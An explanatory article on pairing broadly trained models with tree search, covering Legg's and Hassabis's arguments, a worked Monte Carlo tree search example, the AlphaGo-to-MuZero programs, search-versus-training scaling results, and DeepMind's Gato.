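# Combining broadly trained models with tree search to reach superhuman performance in specific domains

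## The proposal and how tree search works

One approach in artificial intelligence combines a generalist model with tree search. A generalist model is a single neural network trained on data from many domains. The usual example is a large language model, which learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. Tree search explores possible sequences of steps (moves in a game, lines of a proof, edits to a piece of code) as a branching tree and spends more computation on the promising branches. The model proposes steps and estimates how good their results are, and the search tries many sequences before the system commits to one. The aim is to perform better than the model can alone and, in some domains, better than the best human specialists.

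The approach grew out of board games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, so there are roughly 10¹²³ possible games. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰. No computer can enumerate all the possible games of either. Chess programs instead combined a very fast search over the moves ahead with rules of thumb for scoring positions, which human experts wrote by hand. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in a Stanford conversation presented by McDowell (2026) that this method has never worked for Go, where every stone has the same worth and the strongest players rely on pattern and intuition.

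DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its rules of thumb instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its "policy networks", which select moves, and its "value networks", which evaluate positions. The policy networks make the tree narrower by letting the search skip most of the 250 options. The tree is also shallower, because the search can stop after a few moves and use a value network's estimate instead of searching the rest of the game.

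The proposal is to add the kind of tree search used by AlphaGo, which could only play Go, to broadly trained language models. The language models that followed AlphaGo a few years later had some ability at nearly everything, but they generated their answers one token at a time, without tree search.

### The case that Legg and Hassabis made

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, argued for this proposal in October 2023 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. (Legg uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do.) Patel had asked whether language models need search as well as learning, and Legg thought that they do, at least for creative problem solving. He said that current models mimic the human ingenuity in their training data. They can blend what is there, such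 as by retelling Harry Potter as a Kanye West rap, which nobody had done before. But solutions that are not blends of old ones are "hidden gems" in a space of possibilities, and finding them requires searching that space.

Legg's example was Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first took for a mistake. He said that the move did not come from the human games in AlphaGo's training data, and that AlphaGo identified it as unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. He did not expect systems to go truly beyond their training data "until we have powerful search in the process".

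Legg also had a theoretical reason. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, adds search and a reward signal to an ideal sequence predictor. No computer can run AIXI because the ideal predictor is not computable. But if the ideal agent is a predictor plus search, then building a very good practical predictor already solves much of the problem. Legg regarded foundation models (large, broadly trained models) as very good predictors.

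The Move 37 argument supports a somewhat weaker conclusion than the one Legg drew. It shows that search can find a move that pure imitation would have missed, but not that the search has to be a separate program that builds a tree. A mathematician who jots down several approaches, follows each a little way and drops the bad ones is also searching. The argument also depends on every game of Go having a winner. This made it possible to train AlphaGo to estimate who was ahead, and it used that estimate to recognize the move as good. In a field without clear winners, a search could find an equally good idea and discard it.

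Hassabis put the same proposal in more practical terms in Patel's 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, where he called tree search on top of language models "a super promising direction". He thought large models first had to become more accurate predictors of the world, which was necessary but probably not sufficient. DeepMind was working on adding planning mechanisms like those of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. He said such a system might chain lines of reasoning together and use search to explore massive spaces of possibility.

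Patel then asked whether a system could learn everything from scratch, as AlphaZero had, without the language model. Hassabis saw no theoretical obstacle and said that some people at Google DeepMind work on this. But he thought it made no sense to throw away the knowledge people have already collected, so he would start with a large model "as a kind of prior". In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities one holds before looking at the evidence. Here the large model supplies those probabilities, and the search then gathers evidence. Hassabis was "betting" that the final AGI system would contain large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, with planning search on top.

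Hassabis has returned to the idea several times since. At Davos, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, asked him how a model could keep learning after its training ends. Hassabis pointed to AlphaZero's methods and asked, "can we blend that", meaning with the big foundation models. He was discussing continual learning rather than search specifically, and he added that games are much easier than the messy real world. He was more explicit in his March essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), where he expected a combination of three ingredients to prove critical for AGI: the world models in Gemini (Google's family of large models), AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialised tools. He also wrote that the latest Gemini models use some of the AlphaGo and AlphaZero techniques, but he did not name them.

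In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* (April 2026), Hassabis said that DeepMind was revisiting old ideas, including Monte Carlo tree search, at today's scale. He also described the "thinking" modes of current models, in which a model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, as a return of aspects of AlphaGo's approach. The second remark broadens the proposal considerably, from external search to internal search. In external search, a separate program builds the tree and calls the model at each node. In internal search, the model explores alternatives within its own output, without a separate program to track them. If internal search succeeds, that supports Legg's claim that creativity needs search, but it counts against the need for anything like AlphaZero's machinery.

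These are all forecasts by the two people with perhaps the most reason to think well of AlphaGo's methods. Hassabis, at least, presents his as forecasts.

### The parts of the system

A policy is the part of a model that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Given a Go position, AlphaGo's policy assigns a probability to each legal move. A language model already has a policy because it is trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, which is why "prior" is a natural term for such a model.

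A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, define it as the expected sum of future rewards,

v ≈ E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …],

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the rewards at the coming steps, E is the average over the ways things could go, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In a board game the only reward arrives at the end (they use +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), so without discounting v is simply the expected result. A language model has no value function as standard equipment. Its training contains nothing that corresponds to winning, and whoever wants to search with it has to train a value function separately, ask the model in words for a rating, or find some substitute.

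A world model is anything that supplies the state that follows from a step. It can be the exact rules of chess, the machine that runs a computer program, or a learned predictor. MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, works without the rules of the game. One learned function turns the observed board into a list of numbers, and another takes those numbers and a candidate move and returns the numbers for the next state, along with a predicted reward. The numbers need not describe the board, as long as they yield good predictions of reward, value and policy. Legg told Patel that foundation models are "world models of a kind", and Hassabis uses the term in the same loose way. A language model that can suggest good steps may still be unable to predict their results reliably over many steps, and errors in a learned world model can accumulate as the search goes deeper.

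A verifier is a procedure that judges whether a finished attempt succeeded. In Go, the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, which is both a formal language and a program, determines whether a proof is valid by checking every step. For code, a test suite runs the program on sample inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. A value function is usually wrong to some degree because it estimates in the middle of an attempt. A good verifier doesn't have to estimate because it judges the finished result, although a test suite with gaps will let a faulty program through. Patel asked Hassabis what would play the role of AlphaGo's concrete win condition for a language model's thoughts. Hassabis conceded that specifying the goal is extremely easy in games and can be a lot harder in the real world, though he thought that scientific problems usually offer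 some way to do it.

"Superhuman" has several definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, calls AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold superhuman in single domains. It reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues uses percentages. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a superhuman system outperforms 100% of humans, and the level below, "virtuoso", starts at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That table lists AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman and AlphaGo as virtuoso.

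For judging a particular system, it is useful to define "superhuman" narrowly, as better than the best human specialists at a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions can decide the result. A program that beats every grandmaster with a minute per move may lose if it gets a hundredth of a second, and a grandmaster is harder to beat when allowed to use a chess engine. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human standard also changes over time, since people become more capable as their technology improves.

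### One simulation, step by step

AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Each node in the tree is a position, and the root is the position in which the program has to choose a move. MCTS grows the tree by repeated simulations and averages their results at each node. A simulation goes from the root to a new node and then updates every node it passed. "Monte Carlo" refers to chance, because older programs judged a new node by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Each simulation has four stages.

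The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a step, moves to the node it leads to, picks again, and continues until it takes a step that no earlier simulation has taken. At each node it chooses the step with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value that earlier simulations returned after taking this step, here on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P is the probability that the policy gave the step. N is the number of earlier simulations that chose a step at this node, and n is the number of those that chose this one. The designers set the constant c, which determines the weight of the second term relative to the first.

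The first term, Q, is higher for steps that have gone well so far. The second is a bonus for steps that the policy rates highly and the search has not yet tried much. The bonus shrinks each time the program takes the step, because n is in the denominator, and grows slowly while the program tries other steps, because √N is in the numerator. Without the bonus, the program would settle on whichever step looked best after a few tries. If the bonus were enormous, the program would divide its tries according to the policy and largely ignore the results.

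The next stage is expansion, in which the world model supplies the position that follows from the untried step and the program adds it to the tree as a new node. The policy assigns a probability to each step from this node, and these steps all start with n = 0.

In the evaluation stage, the value function gives the new position a number, say 0.61. In most modern programs, this single estimate replaces the random games. If the position ends the game, the rules determine the true result, so no estimate is needed.

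Backup, the last stage, carries the new value back up the path to the root. At each node on the way, the program adds one to the count for the step it took and updates that step's average to include the new value. Suppose a step had n = 15 and Q = 0.45, so its values add up to 6.75. Adding a new value of 0.61 brings the sum to 7.36 over 16 simulations, and Q becomes 0.46. In a two-player game, the program has to convert the value to the other player's point of view at every level, since 0.61 for one player is 0.39 for the other.

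The next simulation then begins at the root with slightly different numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulations for each move in board games. After the last simulation, MuZero picks its move with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root, though in serious play such programs commonly take the most visited move. The visit count is a safer guide than Q because a move can have a high average after three lucky simulations, but it can collect hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

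### A worked example

Suppose there are three moves to choose from, c is 1.5, and 100 simulations have gone through the root, so √N is 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.111 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.05 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.35 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.328 | 0.778 |

For A, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 81, or 0.111. The policy assigns A the highest probability, but its 80 visits have removed most of its bonus. C gets the next simulation, although it has the lowest average of the three, because the policy assigns it a probability of 35% and the search has visited it only 15 times.

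Suppose C's average stays at 0.45. Its bonus shrinks with every visit, so its score falls from 0.778 to 0.760, 0.745, 0.730 and, after four simulations, 0.718. That is now below B's score, which has risen from 0.725 to 0.727 because N has grown while B's visit count has not changed. The fifth simulation therefore goes to B, a move to which the policy assigned a probability of 5%.

If B's average of 0.60 was a fluke of having only five visits, it will drop and the search will drift back towards A. If all three averages hold, B will overtake A. The scores at the root stay roughly level as the search goes on, and solving for the visit counts that keep them level at 800 simulations gives B about half of the visits, A about 37% and C about 12%. At 10,000 simulations, B has about 85%. A program that stopped after 100 simulations would play A, its policy's first choice, while the same program with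 the same network would play B after 800. Test-time compute, which is computation spent on a problem after training has finished, can improve a decision in this way. The example is also a small version of Legg's story about Move 37, in which the move seemed unlikely, then plausible, and then good on inspection.

### Why a better model needs less search

The same formula shows roughly how many simulations it takes before the search tries an unlikely move. Suppose that the program counts an untried move as a loss (Q = 0) until its first visit, and that the other moves have scores of about 0.6. The untried move has n = 0, so its score is c · P · √N, and the search tries it when this reaches 0.6. With c at 1.5 and P at 5%, that takes 64 simulations. With P at 0.1% it takes 160,000, and with P at 0.01% it takes 16 million. The number of simulations grows with the inverse square of the probability,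 so halving the probability quadruples it. If the policy gives the move a probability of zero, its bonus stays at zero however many simulations the program runs.

A better value function also reduces the amount of search needed. If its estimate at a new node is close to the true value, the program learns most of what it can about the position from one visit. With a noisy or biased estimate, it has to search deeper and average over many more positions before Q is reliable.

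Hassabis illustrated the trade-off for Patel by comparing how much different players search before each decision. A brute-force chess engine like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, looks at perhaps millions of possible moves, AlphaGo and AlphaZero look at around tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster looks at a few hundred. He inferred that the brute-force engines have no real model of the game beyond their heuristics, that AlphaGo has "quite a decent model", and that the top human players have a much richer one. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he described the same trade-off in terms of when the computation happens. Training is a massive computation done in advance that compresses knowledge into the network, and during play the network narrows the 10¹⁷⁰ possible Go positions to a small set of plausible ones.

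The comparison counts positions but not the computation each one takes. Deep Blue's hand-written scoring took little, while AlphaZero has to run a neural network at every node. Patel objected in the interview that even AlphaGo needed a lot of computation for this reason, and that a large language model needs far more per call than a Go network does. If one call took one second, 800 simulations run one after another would take over 13 minutes for one step of one problem. Hassabis replied that computation gets cheaper every year and that better models need fewer calls. The second point answers the objection only if the model improves faster than its computation per call grows. It also raises a possible problem for the proposal, since a model could become so good at suggesting steps that tree search would add little.

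It is not obvious in advance where the combination works. Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in a problem: a space of possibilities too large for brute force, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. He believes many problems meet these conditions. Board games meet all three fully, while formal proofs, computer programs and arguments in ordinary language meet them to differing degrees. The record of attempts in those fields can therefore test his view.

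It is equally uncertain whether gains in one domain carry over to others. A search like the one above chooses among A, B and C in one position and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The weights change only if someone trains the network on what the search found, and that training teaches it about that game. In 2024, Hassabis saw "evidence of some transfer" between skills in large models and wanted a lot more of it. If gains from search do transfer, a few domains with good verifiers could improve a generalist model in every domain. Otherwise, each domain needs its own verifier, training and search.

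## AlphaGo to MuZero: what search adds to a trained network

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published four game-playing programs that combine a trained network with MCTS: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each relied on less human knowledge than the one before it. DeepMind also ran AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero with the search switched off, which shows how much the search added to the network's strength.

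### How AlphaGo learned

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the next move in games between strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server. The network was right 57% of the time on positions outside its training data, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They also trained a much simpler policy that was right only 24% of the time but picked a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

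Next, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more probable and the moves from its losses less probable. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The team trained the value network last. They first trained it to predict the winners of the human games, but it memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could recognize the game instead of evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each,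 which brought the error to about 0.23 on both training and new positions.

During play, AlphaGo's search evaluated a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick game that the crude policy played from that position to the end.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing parts and holding a tournament at five seconds per move. They reported the results as Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game (counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½) is

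1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means an expected score of about 76%, 400 points means 91%, and 800 points means 99%.

| Version of AlphaGo (single machine) | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search without the policy network (a simpler policy in its place) | 2,077 |
| Search without the quick games | 2,177 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
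| Full program | 2,890 |

The full program leads the bare policy network by 1,373 points, so the bare network would win about one game in 2,700 against it. This gap does not measure the effect of search alone, because the bare network also lacked the value network and the quick games. In the table, though, the search was much weaker when any of its guides was missing.

Unexpectedly, the policy network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger one that had trained against itself. Silver and colleagues suggested that humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best move. A search can correct a poor first choice, but it takes a very long time to reach a move that its policy has nearly ruled out. This is mildly encouraging for the use of language models in search, since they have also learned from the varied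 attempts of many people.

### Lee Sedol and move 37

The published version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, but won only 3–2 in five informal games at a faster pace. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and DeepMind had trained its value network on games that AlphaGo played using search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind had repeated this procedure several times. AlphaGo beat Lee, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1.

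Google estimated from its data that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Humans can therefore find moves this rare, and move 37 was new only in that a program had found it.

AlphaGo's search settings let it try unlikely moves like move 37 much sooner than the search in the previous section's example, which took 16 million simulations to try a move with a probability of 0.01%. That example counted untried moves as losses and set the constant c to 1.5. AlphaGo counted an untried move as an even game, and the version that played Fan Hui set c to 5. With these settings, if move 37 had a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other moves led to a 55% chance of winning, the search would first try it after roughly 60,000 simulations. Each processor thread played about 1,000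 quick games per second, so a program spread over many machines could run that many simulations within one turn. After the first visit, further visits depended on how well the move was evaluated.

Hassabis wrote in his 2026 essay that move 37 signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. One move in a game with exact rules is weak evidence for that, and the later systems are a better test.

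### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. It has one network with two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. The network starts with random weights and improves iteratively.

The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every position it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

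(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. The adjusted network guides the search in the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

In the previous section's example, the policy gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, while 800 simulations divided the visits about 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12. Those visit shares become the network's training targets. If the network matched them exactly, the second term would fall from 1.84 to 0.97. In practice, each training step changes the network only slightly, and it also has to fit many other positions. If training raised B's probability from 5% to 20%, then on the previous section's assumptions the search would try B after 4 simulations instead of 64, and it could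 spend the other 60 looking further ahead. It would find things that the new network misses, and these would become the next targets.

This is a form of distillation, training a model to produce directly what a search or another model found. It only helps if the search is better than the network that guides it. If the network overestimated the value of some kind of position, the search would steer towards such positions and the network would learn to do the same. AlphaGo Zero's main protection is the game result z, which is determined by the rules of Go rather than by the network. A program that steers towards bad positions loses games, and training on those losses corrects its estimates.

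The program also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the root of the search tree, so that it can still try moves to which its policy gives low probability. A new version of the network replaces the current best in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it. Neither precaution trains the network on positions that self-play rarely reaches, a weakness relevant to the attacks that later beat superhuman Go programs.

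After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it defeated that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Yet it learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

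The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This supports Legg's view that imitation alone has limits. Some of the improvement over the earlier AlphaGo also came from the network's design, in addition to the loop. When the team trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

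It is less clear whether human knowledge helps as a starting point. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The match shows that a Go program can do without human games, but not that they held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and quick simulated games. Learning without human games is unusually easy in Go, because even two random players finish their game and one of them wins. If nearly every random attempt failed, as in writing a proof, the outcome z would almost always be the same and the network would have little to learn from. Hassabis's plan to start from a large model makes more sense in such fields.

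### The same network with and without search

The 40-day AlphaGo Zero provides the clearest measurement of what search adds during play. The network alone, playing the move with the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. By the formula above, this gap of 2,130 points gives the network alone an expected score of about one win in 211,000 games. That figure extrapolates from comparisons of both with players of intermediate strength, and small errors in the ratings would change it considerably. The formula can be checked for smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master implies a score of 87%, close to the 89 games it won out of 100, although that match allowed more time per move.

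The bare network was still a strong player. Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, only 89 points above the bare network, although that AlphaGo searched with 176 graphics processors. The bare network would be expected to score about 37% against it. Training had thus made a network that looks at each position once nearly as strong as a large search program. Fan Hui was rated 2,908 in the 2016 paper, whose scale the later ratings follow. But the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the bare network would score about 2% against it. By these ratings, the network alone played at a professional level, and search made it superhuman.

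The 2,130 points also leave out part of the search's contribution. The network that played without search during games had still learned its policy from search results. A network never trained on search results would presumably have been weaker.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero became stronger than the programs it was compared with in all three games, with a larger margin in shogi than in chess. In Go it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the board's symmetries. AlphaGo Zero had trained on rotated and mirrored copies of each position, which does not work in chess because pawns move in only one direction.

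AlphaZero also searched selectively. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won their match while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions, as one would expect if a better policy and value function reduce the need for search.

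*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. AlphaZero's learning algorithm is general, but it does not produce a generalist model. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights each time, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess could help it play Go. Such a network is also built for the board and moves of its game. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, takes in a 19 × 19 grid and returns 362 probabilities, one for each point and one for passing, so it cannot represent a knight's move.

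All three programs still needed the rules. AlphaGo Zero used them during the search to list the legal moves, work out the position after each one and score finished games. MuZero replaced them inside the search with a learned world model, so the same method could be used on Atari video games, where a program sees only the screen and isn't given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero set a new standard on Atari and was still superhuman in chess, shogi and Go. Earlier programs that learned without a world model had done well on Atari but were far behind in games that need precise lookahead.

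MuZero learns its world model from recorded play. Starting from a position in a past game, the network takes in the moves that followed, one at a time, and predicts the policy, value and reward at each step. Training compares the predicted policy with the share of search visits each move received, the predicted value with the later results, and the predicted reward with the actual reward.

MuZero's search does not use the game's rules, but its training still needs an external verifier to supply a reward. In Go, something outside the network has to apply the real rules and determine who won, and on Atari the game has to supply a score. Without these, MuZero could learn what tends to happen next but would have no basis for ranking outcomes.

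It also needs a great deal of practice in each environment, because it can learn what its actions do only by observing their effects. In this line of work, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run. A computer can restart a game as often as needed, but laboratory experiments and business negotiations take time and money. If a model learns from too few of them, the search will use wrong predictions about what follows from a step.

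### How much training is a search worth?

Since the network learns from the search, more training should reduce the search needed later. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training.

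Where extra training still helped, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Each increase in board size, such as from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8, multiplied the minimum computation for perfect play by seven.

Jones then varied the search used during play, from 1 node to 512, for networks trained on the 9 × 9 board. He found that with ten times the training compute, a player could reach the same strength using about one fifteenth of the test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node. If the network's size stays the same, a player that needed 512 nodes would need about 34 after ten times the training, and two or three after a hundred times.

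Jones was surprised that search and training traded off almost evenly, because he had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network over all the positions it may meet. Training also uses far more compute in total than the search for a single move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of Jones's results, estimates that one node takes about 4 million arithmetic operations for a small network, so searching 478 fewer nodes per move would save about 2 billion operations. If the extra training took a run from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, the most Jones allowed for the 9 × 9 board, it would reduce total compute only after about 46 million moves. Extra training is therefore the better use of compute for a program that makes a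 vast number of decisions, while extra search is better for one that has to get a few difficult decisions right.

Later work supports parts of these findings. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* ran no new experiment, but fitted a curve to Jones's data that predicted the effect of larger searches from that of smaller ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training computation in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, and that strength also grew predictably with network size.

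In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much weaker than their scaling curve predicted. If the curve applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have reached higher ratings in the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger. But they warned that it might not apply, because these games have larger boards, more possible moves and different ways of winning. Jones's networks were also small. One that played 9 × 9 Hex perfectly had 500,000 parameters, about a fortieth as many as a typical Go network.

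Larger networks also take longer to evaluate each position, as Neumann and Gros noted. In the 2016 AlphaGo experiments, Silver and colleagues tried a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It beat AlphaGo's standard policy network in 69% of games without search but won only 5% with search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5 and the program could examine far fewer positions in the same time. The same problem could arise for a large language model, whose evaluations are much slower still.

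Jones's exchange rate gives at most a rough scale for Go. At the speed it searched during training, AlphaGo Zero could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds. If ten times the training replaced fifteen times the search in Go too, the network alone would need about 4,500 times as much training to match that search.

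## Gato and general chatbots at chess: broad training without tree search

AlphaZero used one learning method but a separate network for each game. In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, which used the same network weights for every task and did no search. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato is a transformer, like large language models, and has 1.18 billion parameters. Its results, and those of the general chatbots that researchers now test at chess, show roughly how much skill in one domain a model gains from broad training without search.

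### How Gato worked

A transformer predicts what comes next in a sequence, so DeepMind had to turn every kind of data into sequences of tokens. It split text into tokens as for a language model, split each image into a row of small patches, and turned each button press into a token. For numbers such as the torque on a robot's joint, it divided the range into small intervals and gave each its own token. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) explains that the data from all the tasks then form flat sequences, and the network trains on them much as a language model trains on text.

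A recorded Atari game consists of the patches of one screen, then the button the player pressed, then the next screen, and so on. Gato learns to predict the buttons but not the screens, because DeepMind counted only text and actions in the training loss. During play, Gato receives a screen, produces an action and gets the next screen from the game. A recording of the task at the start of the sequence can show it what to do. Gato can look back over 1,024 tokens, which Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, put at perhaps 50 Atari screens.

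Gato is therefore only a policy. It has no value function, and because it was not trained to predict screens, it has no world model for a search to use. A commenter in *A Generalist Agent*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the announcement, also pointed out that Gato cannot simulate the results of several actions before choosing one.

DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. For games and robotics, most of the training recordings came from other programs that had each learned a single task, in many cases over more than 100 million steps. Gato passed 50% of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random actions earn 0% and the expert earns 100%. It came close to the experts on over 200 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of simulated 3D worlds. On Atari it beat the average human score in 23 games. The Gato paper calls this superhuman, but the average human score is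 far below the scores of the best human specialists. A version trained only on Atari did better than Gato.

### Why imitation stops near the expert

For each recorded action, Gato's training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the expert took. The loss does not include the game's score. If the expert presses left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time in some situation, the loss is smallest when Gato assigns those same probabilities, even if right is always the better choice.

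AlphaGo Zero's policy was trained on almost the same expression, but its targets came from its own search and improved as the network did. Gato's targets are recordings, which don't change as Gato improves.

A network that imitates an expert can still slightly outperform that expert. For example, if pressing left is the better choice and the expert occasionally slips, a copy that always presses left avoids those slips. A network could also outperform a mediocre player by training on only that player's best games. But both methods only select from recorded behaviour, so the network can't find out whether an action that no expert tried would have worked.

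### The dispute of 2022

Sourbut, who said he was playing devil's advocate, argued that Gato was no more general than the collection of experts DeepMind had distilled into it. He compared it with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which learned each game by trial and error with a network of just over a million parameters. 604 networks of that size, one for each of Gato's tasks, would have roughly 700 million parameters in total, fewer than Gato has, though robot control and image captioning might need larger networks.

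Other critics asked why anyone would use Gato. DeepMind needed the expert programs before it could train Gato, so someone with a new task could instead fine-tune the most similar expert by training it further on a small amount of new data. The critics saw Gato as much like a folder containing all the expert programs. They thought a result was important if it made something possible, better or cheaper, and they did not see that Gato did any of these.

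Gato's defenders replied that the experts are not always available to fine-tune. An expert can be a human, a search program too slow for everyday use, or a simulated robot with information that a real robot lacks. Gato can also learn a new task by fine-tuning, and mixing in some of the old data keeps it from forgetting earlier tasks. The defenders were impressed that one fairly small network could handle so many tasks without interference between them, which had been a common problem in earlier attempts. They also expected larger versions to improve, as language models had after the first GPT models did worse than specialist systems on most tasks.

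To test transfer, DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training data and compared how quickly different versions of the model learned them from expert recordings. Some versions had trained on all the other data, some only on related tasks, some only on data without any control tasks, and some had no earlier training. On a simulated physics task and a task with a simulated robot arm, training on related tasks helped and unrelated data made little difference. Images and text seem to have helped somewhat in DeepMind Lab, where the scenes look fairly natural. In the Atari game Boxing, every kind of earlier training led to worse results than no earlier training.

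These results support the critics' description of Gato. They are weaker evidence about larger models, because the comparison used a version with only 364 million parameters. Sourbut also wanted results on more than the four held-out tasks, only one of which was an Atari game. In October 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network between tasks, but reported the hope that scale and a better formulation of the problem would change this.

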